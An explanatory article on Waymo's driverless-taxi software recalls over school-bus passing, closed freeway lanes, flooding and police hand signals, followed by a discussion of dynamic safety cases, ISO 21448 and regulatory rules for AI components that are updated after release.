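Waymo, an Alphabet subsidiary, runs driverless taxis in US cities. It has repaired its fleet's software several times since late 2025, and two kinds of failure, passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes, recurred after a repair. Much of the evidence is public because manufacturers must report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Such a report counts as a recall even if the manufacturer sends the repair over the air and every car stays on the road.

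The filings give Waymo's own account of each cause and don't identify which parts of the software Waymo trained on data. The case is therefore evidence about repairing a whole driving system, not any one learned component within it.

### School buses: the first repair

Waymo's cars had a feature to keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), after this update the software could treat a car stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and the car could drive on while the bus's red lamps were still flashing.

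Waymo's monitoring found the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then continued before the stop arm had retracted. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped at a side street beside a school bus, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off. A news report about the Atlanta incident led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) estimates that the fleet drove about two million miles a week and considers it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

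During October, Waymo's engineers found out why its cars were passing buses with extended stop arms more often. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a repair without waiting for the next regular release. The repair reached all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known event. Waymo knew of 12 citations for this behaviour, the last on 14 November.

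The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by then. TTNews' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* quotes a letter from the district's lawyer, who complained that five of them came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Some cars didn't get the repair until 17 November, so these five violations don't show that it failed.

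The district asked Waymo to stop driving while students were travelling to and from school. Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, and said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. According to the filing, Waymo's safety board had looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing gives no figures for this.

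### A wrong answer from a remote assistant

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reported on 20 January that the Austin school district's count of violations had reached 24, although Waymo had tested its software with the district's own buses in December.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, published a preliminary account of one of the later cases in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). According to the account, a school bus stopped on a four-lane street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, in clear weather and daylight, with its red lamps flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

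Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and while it waited, a fourth car passed. The assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none crashed.

The Waymo car correctly stopped and requested help, but it treated one person's answer as permission to go. The November repair addressed a different step, in which a car determined by itself that it was blocking a bus, so even a fully successful repair would not have prevented the car from driving past this bus.

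The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. It is also looking at a violation two days later involving a bus on a special-needs route.

### Most incidents came after the repair

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a new investigation into whether the repair had worked. The agency said it did so because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo finished the update, but it did not publish a count.

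A majority sounds damning, but the period after the repair was much longer. Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the end of the rollout. The following year contained roughly 35 weeks of school. The weekly number of incidents could therefore have fallen or risen, depending on how large the majority is:

| Share of incidents after the repair | Weekly number, compared with before |
|---|---|
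| 51% | About a quarter |
| 81% | About the same |
| 90% | About double |

This calculation assumes that all the earlier incidents fell within those eight weeks. If some were older, the weekly number before the repair was lower, and the repair looks less effective. It looks more effective after accounting for the growth of the fleet. The recall of December 2025 covered 3,067 vehicles, and *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the driverless fleet at 4,488 in November 2026, so the same weekly number would mean fewer incidents per car. School districts and police had probably also started to watch for Waymo cars, which would raise the number of reports without any change in the driving.

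Austin's own counts point slightly towards improvement, but they are too small to show that the repair helped. The district had 19 violations by 24 November, about ten weeks after the faulty release reached most of the fleet. It had five more by 20 January, over about five weeks of school. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would have been about a 14 percent chance of five or fewer of the 24 violations falling in the later period.

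Later incidents show that Waymo's cars were still passing school buses illegally a year after the repair. It is unclear whether they did so less often per bus encountered.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo began taking passengers onto California freeways in November 2025, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*. In the table below, the events up to June come from Waymo's amended filing of 2 July (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*, 2026). The autumn dates come from The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a blog post that summarises the November filings.

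| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six events in Phoenix: cars drive past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones |
| After 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has better information about closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
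| 8 June | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 vehicles |
| 16–29 June | New software reaches all driverless vehicles |
| 25 June | Waymo starts to return to freeways |
| 1 October–6 November | Eight events in closed freeway lanes |
| 9 November | Three more |
| 11 November | California bans Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 19 November | Waymo files another recall, for 4,488 vehicles |

The April measures were mostly operational, such as better awareness of closures, and did not prevent the events of 18 May. According to Waymo's filing, the cars in those events failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June software addressed both problems and made cars slow down when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help cars that had entered one.

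On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into a closed work zone on US 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car tried to get past California Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called the freeway operation an "imminent hazard" and banned it until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the department pointed out Waymo had already taken corrective action for similar incidents in May. After the ban, Waymo also took its driverless cars off freeways in its other markets.

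Waymo had no finished repair when it filed the new recall. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports Waymo's statement that, in unusual circumstances, a car may enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Until it has a remedy, Waymo is keeping its cars off freeways, which removes the danger but also suspends freeway service.

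### Whether the freeway failures were the same

In both the spring and autumn failures, a car drove where the road was closed, but the causes may have differed. The June repair may have worked only for closures similar to the ones that prompted it. A later release may also have broken something that the June software did correctly, as the August 2025 release did with school buses. Waymo's published explanations don't show whether either of these happened.

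The encounter with the Highway Patrol probably belongs in a separate group, because the June software improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. A rolling traffic break can happen outside construction zones.

The counts show no large improvement. The June filing describes 13 events over 38 days in spring, and AutoSpies reports 11 over 40 days in autumn, when the fleet was somewhat larger. But nobody outside Waymo knows how many freeway miles the cars drove or how many closures they encountered, and Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring. The 13 events are also a minimum, because the filing mentions "other events" without describing them.

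The 13 failures are not independent. Twelve of them happened on two days, five in Phoenix and seven in the Bay Area. Cars with identical software make the same mistakes, so one badly handled closure can add seven failures to the total. Counting closures would therefore be more informative than counting cars.

Clustering also makes quiet periods hard to interpret. The incidents in the new recall begin on 1 October, 14 weeks after the return to freeways. If there were none in between, the June repair would have looked successful in September.

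### Other repairs in the same year

Waymo also had to repair how its cars responded to flooded roads. On some faster roads, they slowed down for a flooded lane that might be impassable but didn't stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May. By 20 April, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps as an interim remedy while it worked on the software. CBS News reports that Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were entering flooded streets.

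The other recall of 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. On 8 May, an officer signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross-traffic then briefly hid the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved off and collided with another vehicle. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, about two weeks before it filed the recall.

The fleet had five recalls in less than twelve months. In the school-bus and hand-signal cases, the cars stopped correctly but did not stay stopped. In the flood case, they detected the hazard but responded too weakly. By Waymo's account, most of these failures were in how the car responded to something it had already detected, so a better object detector would have prevented only some of them. The freeway closures are the clearest exception, since some of those cars never recognised the construction zone. The 12 January incident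 also differed, because the car's uncertainty about the lamps led to a human error.

### Waymo's injury record

Waymo's main defence is that its cars hurt far fewer people than human drivers do. BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* gives the company's figures as 80 percent fewer crashes with injuries, 91 percent fewer with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer involving pedestrians. The Waymo safety chief's statement that the cars have "12 times fewer" pedestrian injury crashes repeats the 92 percent figure, since one twelfth is about 8 percent.

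The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) provides a partly independent check. The newspaper's own analysis of federal data found that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling, although its accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the company added cars. This supports the view that the cars are improving overall, but it compares Waymo with its own past, so it doesn't test the comparison with human drivers.

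Even if Waymo's figures are right, they are weak evidence of how safely its cars behave around school buses. A car that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone adds nothing to an injury count, and the recall filing reports no collisions from the fault. School buses are also a small part of the driving. Education Week (2026) reported that Waymo's safety chief spoke in January of "thousands of school bus encounters weekly", when the fleet was already covering about two million miles a week. A fleet could therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still not be safe enough around children getting off a bus.

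Human drivers are a poor standard here, since five vehicles besides the Waymo car passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's cars could be better than human drivers, as the company claims, and still commit violations too often.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries, according to Waymo. NHTSA is investigating whether the car drove cautiously enough for a school at drop-off time.

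### The data that would decide the question

NHTSA asked Waymo for most of the necessary data in December 2025. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it told Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus and to give, for every incident, the software version, the time of any request for remote assistance, and the contributing causes.

With those answers, anyone could calculate violations per thousand stopped buses for each release and each cause. Three results are possible, and they would mean different things:

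- If cars still drive off because they think they are blocking the bus, the November repair failed.
- If that cause has vanished and wrong answers from assistants account for most of the rest, the repair worked and a different part of the system needs one.
- If each cause disappears after its repair but new ones replace it at the same rate, every repair works and the fleet gets no safer around school buses.

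Only a falling total per stopped bus, across several releases, would show that the repairs are converging on a low failure rate.

Waymo could measure its rate of school-bus violations fairly quickly. If its cars met 3,000 stopped buses a week, ten weeks without a violation would show with 95 percent confidence, by the $3/n$ rule, that the rate is below one in 10,000. The count has to include violations that Waymo's own monitoring misses. The stop-arm cameras on Austin's buses are a useful check because they don't rely on the car's own perception system. They also film human drivers, so they could be used to test Waymo's comparison with those drivers, provided that someone counts the vehicles that stopped as well as those that didn't.

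For freeways, the equivalent figure is the share of closures that the cars handle correctly. Calculating it requires a list of every closure on their routes, including the ones they passed without trouble, and the software version each car was running. Waymo's driverless cars can't add to that evidence while they are off the freeways. The company can still test there with specialists behind the wheel, but the results would have the same weaknesses as disengagement records.

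## Assurance that continues after release

Waymo changed its fleet's software several times within a year, while road closures and school-bus stops changed around the fleet. Test results for one release can't support a claim about such a fleet for long. Safety engineers write a safety case to state what they claim and on what grounds.

### Safety cases, static and dynamic

A safety case consists of a claim that a system is safe in a stated context, evidence, and an argument that connects the two. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, note that standards and regulations require safety cases in nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control. Engineers split the main claim into smaller ones until a test result or a proof can support each, and write down their assumptions. For the school-bus detector, a small claim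 might be that it recognises flashing lamps from 80 metres in dry daylight. The evidence would be a set of test clips, and one assumption would be that the city's buses look like those in the clips.

Engineers finish a static safety case before release, but in an open world its assumptions can later become false. The assumption about the city's buses was true on the day of release and became false when the district bought LED models. Denney and colleagues describe the attitude behind static safety cases as the belief that if experience in operation forces a change to the argument, the argument was invalid to begin with. That judgment is too harsh when the conditions themselves have changed.

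*Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) proposed safety cases that engineers maintain throughout a system's life. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) works out the details for an aircraft that uses a camera to taxi. It links the safety argument to indicators, each combining a metric, a threshold and an exposure. One indicator allows at most one departure from the side of the runway in a million taxi operations. If a tenth of all operations take place at dusk on a wet runway with low visibility, the indicator for those conditions allows one departure in 100,000 operations.

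An indicator of accidents reacts slowly because each count takes a million operations to complete. Denney and Pai therefore also define indicators for the safeguards, such as how often the system fails to disconnect a faulty perception network. These failures should be more common than runway departures, so counting them gives an earlier warning.

The indicators are meant to catch what Denney and Pai call practical drift. An operator relaxes a safety margin to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the operator relaxes another. The school-bus company might raise its walking-pace rule to 10 miles an hour and then to 15, because nobody has been hurt. The accident record stays clean while the risk rises above the level originally approved.

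*A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes a "ripple effect", in which one change to a safety case forces many others because requirements, evidence and design information depend on each other. It adds that standards demand such revisions but offer little advice on how to make them. *Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots*, a paper on robots that work beside people, finds that dynamic safety cases still have few practical applications.

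### One claim for the school-bus detector

Suppose the engineers have retrained the detector on LED buses and no longer want the cars to slow down beside every parked lorry. They claim that a car will pass a signalling school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters. Tests on 60,000 independent encounters without a failure support a rate of one in 20,000 for bus designs in the test data. To meet the claim, failures on designs missing from the test data can add at most one in 20,000.

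If the car's monitor makes it stop for 95 percent of unfamiliar buses, the car passes one in 20 of them. The claim then holds as long as the share of unfamiliar buses is no more than

$$\frac{1/20{,}000}{1/20} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

The engineers can write this into the safety case as an assumption and watch it:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | A car passes a signalling school bus at most once in 10,000 encounters |
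| Assumption | At most one stopped bus in 1,000 has a design missing from the test data |
| Indicator | The number of such buses among the last 3,000 the fleet met |
| Threshold | More than three |
| Action | All cars return to walking pace beside any large stopped vehicle that day, and the engineers withdraw the claim until they have retrained and retested the detector |

Suppose the fleet meets 3,000 stopped buses a week. If 5 percent of them switch to a new design, the fleet will meet its fourth new bus after about 80 encounters, on the first school day. If the true share is only one in 10,000, the indicator will cross its threshold by chance in fewer than one week in 3,000.

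The count must come from a source other than the detector, so the engineers could use the school district's vehicle list and have people review recordings. The list also shows new buses before they enter service. In *Closing the gaps*, Burton and McDermid (2023) call such early signs leading indicators and prefer them to lagging ones, such as a police citation after a car has passed a bus.

The monitor's 95 percent figure is the weakest number in this safety case, because nobody can test a monitor on bus designs that don't exist yet. If the monitor missed every unfamiliar bus, the claim would hold only if no more than one bus in 20,000 were unfamiliar. To show that this assumption held, the fleet would need to go 20 weeks without meeting one.

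### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

German law treats compliance with ISO 21448, the standard for hazards in vehicles with nothing broken, as enough for a state-of-the-art safety assessment of an automated car, as Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023) explain in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*. (SOTIF stands for "safety of the intended functionality", the property that the standard covers.)

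The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. The school-bus detector gives an example of each:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A bus with round lamps on a dry day | Low sun that hides the lamps |
| Unknown | A new paint colour that the detector handles correctly | An LED bus, before anyone has thought of one |

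Engineers then work through a loop:

1. They describe the intended function, identify hazards and set acceptance criteria for the risk that will remain.
2. They look for weaknesses in the system and for the conditions that trigger them.
3. If the risk is too high, they change the system or restrict its use, and return to step 1.
4. They test the known scenarios and search for unknown ones, for instance by driving on public roads or varying the details of simulated scenes.
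5. If the results meet the criteria, they recommend release and monitor the vehicles in operation.

Searching turns unknown scenarios into known ones, and changing the system makes known hazardous scenarios safe. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE (2023)*, which analyses automated-driving failures using the standard's concepts, engineers go back and modify the system whenever a check fails, and they handle problems found in operation in the same way.

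The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups, but their size is a poor measure of risk. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024) points out that size in this scheme means the number of scenarios, while risk also depends on how often each occurs and how much harm it does. Making a component safe in a hundred very rare scenarios may reduce risk less than making it safe in low sun.

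The full edition of the standard (ISO, 2022) added a clause on operation, which requires manufacturers to set up field monitoring before release. Reichenbächer and colleagues explain that the risk evaluation may need to be reviewed if a new hazard is found or if the environment or traffic rules change. Either the LED buses or a law about amber lamps could therefore prompt a review. The standard also covers remote assistance that can create a hazard, so a wrong answer like the one in Austin falls within its scope.

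### Why meeting the standard doesn't mean failures have run out

Putze and colleagues quote the two conditions under which engineers may conclude that a system can reach the required safety. The residual risk must be lower than the acceptance criteria, and no known scenario may pose an unreasonable risk to specific road users. A system can meet both conditions even if some unknown hazardous scenarios remain.

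ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that people judge unacceptable in a certain context under "valid societal moral concepts". The standard has no way to measure how many hazardous scenarios remain. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF? (2023)*, a literature review, finds that the standard instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk. Putze and colleagues add that the standard's core clauses don't require anyone to express risk as a number.

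The repair loop for small networks ends when a verifier proves that no counterexample is left. The stopping condition for the loop in ISO 21448 is closer to a weaker form of convergence, in which the failure rate falls below a target, except that the manufacturer has to choose the target and may state it in words.

The standard lists four accepted ways to justify a target:

- The new system is at least as good overall as the one it replaces.
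- The system prevents more harm than it causes.
- Engineers have reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- The system adds very little to the lowest death rate of any age group.

A system can be better than what it replaces even if its maker has not done all that is practicable to reduce risk. Suppose self-driving cars pass signalling buses half as often as human drivers do. If slowing to walking pace would remove most of the remaining risk with few drawbacks, the company still has more to do.

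Under ISO 21448's condition about specific road users, a net reduction in crashes would not be enough if a company knew of a scenario that put children at unreasonable risk. For example, it could not excuse such a risk around school buses by showing that its cars prevent many more ordinary crashes.

Better measurements can inform the judgement but can't replace it. *When and How Severely (2026)* tests networks that turn camera images directly into a driving plan, and sets a separate limit on sensor noise for each driving scenario. A single limit for all six scenarios was too strict for four of them. The method also limits how often a scenario may produce severe changes in the planned path, because two disturbances with the same average error can differ in how often they cause large errors. But the paper leaves open how to derive this second limit from the risk society will accept.

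### From an accepted risk to a test target

When a manufacturer does choose a number, an annex to ISO 21448 shows how to turn it into an amount of testing. Let $A_H$ be the accepted rate of some harm and $R$ the rate of the behaviour that can cause it. Then

$$A_H = R \times P_E \times P_C \times P_S$$

$P_E$ is the chance that the behaviour happens in a situation where it can do harm, $P_C$ is the chance that nobody and nothing then prevents the harm, and $P_S$ is the chance that the harm is severe.

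Suppose the school-bus company accepts one serious injury to a child per 100 million encounters with signalling buses. When a car wrongly passes a bus, a child is in its path one time in 100. The emergency brake then fails to prevent a collision one time in 50, and half of the collisions cause serious injury. Multiplying these three chances gives one serious injury per 10,000 wrongful passes, so the cars may wrongly pass a bus once in 10,000 encounters. The engineers could arrive at the number in their claim this way.

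At 95 percent confidence, the $3/n$ rule requires 30,000 encounters without a pass. Testing directly for serious injuries would require 300 million encounters without an injury. The decomposition makes the test feasible because passing a bus is far more common than injuring a child.

Putze and colleagues object that the method treats the three chances as known constants, although they depend on the system. For example, glare that hides the lamps may also stop the emergency brake from detecting the child. If the brake then fails one time in five, the tolerable rate of passing drops to one in 100,000 and the test grows to 300,000 encounters. The formula also covers only one dangerous behaviour. A car that stops for the bus but sets off too early can injure the same child, so the two behaviours have to share the accepted rate.

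The amount of testing required soon becomes impractical for a whole automated car. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the amount of test driving. Every approach had missing steps or other serious weaknesses, and none could fully replace driving on real roads. The paper also cites a draft standard suggesting that self-driving cars that can hand control back to a person need about as much road testing as today's driver-assistance systems. The usual calculation would give a much higher figure, so the draft's figure is another judgement about how much testing is enough.

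### What other standards require after release

Paterson and colleagues developed AMLAS, a method for building the safety case for a single learned component. Its last stage covers deployment, and engineers repeat it for every update of the component. They log the deployment assumptions, including the expected distribution of inputs, and check that the hardware and software match them. If the component moves to a different chip, they repeat the verification tests on the new chip.

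Besides a runtime monitor with a fallback, AMLAS includes slower monitoring, in which people check whether the safety requirements still make sense. Paterson and colleagues report that a prostate-cancer tool already in clinical use could correctly classify a sample as cancerous but mark too little of the tissue, a hazard that the design-stage analysis had missed. A monitor that checked only the classification would not have detected this error. Paterson and colleagues list as an open question how to monitor whether the requirements and evidence remain valid throughout a component's life.

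UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, centers on the safety case and requires indicators that can reveal when a claim in that case is false. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies the ideas of the automotive standards to AI components and has a clause on measures during operation. None of these documents sets a universal threshold for withdrawing a vehicle, so the manufacturer has to set and defend its own.

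### Official rules for models that change

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) distinguishes "learned" AI, which engineers train and freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The European regulator EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that are frozen at approval and leaves online learning for later. An aircraft maker can still retrain a model, but the new version must go through the approval process for design changes.

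The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some future changes to a medical device when it approves the original device. Congress gave it this power in 2022, and the FDA issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with three parts: the changes it intends to make, the protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. It can then release a change that follows the plan without a new submission, but a significant change outside the plan generally needs one.

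The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust throughout their life. Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, but exempts changes that the provider fixed in advance and documented at the first assessment. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data after sale.

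An amendment in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The duties don't apply directly to cars, which have their own EU approval rules, but lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they revise those rules.

If each approach did apply to the school-bus detector, the results might look like this:

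| Change | Aviation | US medical devices | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for LED lamps | Approval of the new version | Release under the plan, if it covers new lamp designs | No new assessment, if the provider planned the change |
| New law on amber lamps | Approval of the new version | Probably a new submission | Probably a new assessment |
| Learning on the road | Outside the 2024 guidance | Possible under an approved plan | Possible, with controls on feedback |

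The United States has none of these gates for cars. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA mostly acts after a defect appears, as it did with Waymo.

### Slow repair or weaker scrutiny

Under strict re-approval, somebody outside the company examines each version before it can hurt anyone. This matters because retraining can cause errors in unrelated situations, and a company under pressure to release may not look hard for them. But until the review ends, the cars keep meeting LED buses with the old detector. A slow process also encourages companies to save up changes for one large release, which makes it harder to find the cause of a new error.

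A pre-approved plan avoids most of that delay, and it forces the manufacturer to state what a good update would look like before it has one to defend. In exchange, the regulator examines a procedure without seeing the models that will come out of it. Suppose a harmful update has a 5 percent chance of passing the planned test. If engineers try 20 such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

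$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The plan therefore needs to limit the number of attempts or require fresh test data, and someone has to check that the company follows it. Technical limits on what retraining can change would also help.

For a narrow repair, such as recognising a new lamp design, a pre-approved plan with a strict regression test seems better than review by an authority, provided that the fallback protects people in the meantime. An examiner who reads the manufacturer's test results learns nothing about situations the tests left out, so review isn't automatically better. A change in the law is different because the old plan may contain the wrong test.

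### Uncertainty that remains

Burton and McDermid define assurance uncertainty as a lack of knowledge about whether a safety argument is complete and valid, including whether it will stay valid as the system, its surroundings and society's expectations change. No approval process removes this uncertainty. Burton and McDermid hold that some unknown triggering conditions will inevitably remain in a complex automated system. Engineers can put a probability on some gaps in their knowledge, but they may be unaware of others.

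One could object that this is true of bridges and aircraft too, so it doesn't help anyone decide whether to release a particular car. Burton and McDermid answer that the amount of uncertainty differs between tasks and should affect the decision. They expect a system that reads speed-limit signs to be easier to assure than one that recognises pedestrians in a city. Where more doubt remains, the conditions of release and later monitoring have to compensate for it.

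They also describe how a regulator could use the monitoring data. If one manufacturer's cars exceed the accepted accident rate, the regulator can work with that company to improve them. If every manufacturer's cars exceed it, the technical rules may be at fault. For example, if every company's cars fail with school buses, it might be because the rules didn't clearly define when a bus counts as signalling.

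When no suitable standard exists, Burton and McDermid see three options for regulators. Regulators can restrict the system until existing standards cover it, or accept a manufacturer's argument that other measures make it equally safe. If neither is possible, regulators can prohibit the system, which Burton and McDermid admit might seem draconian.
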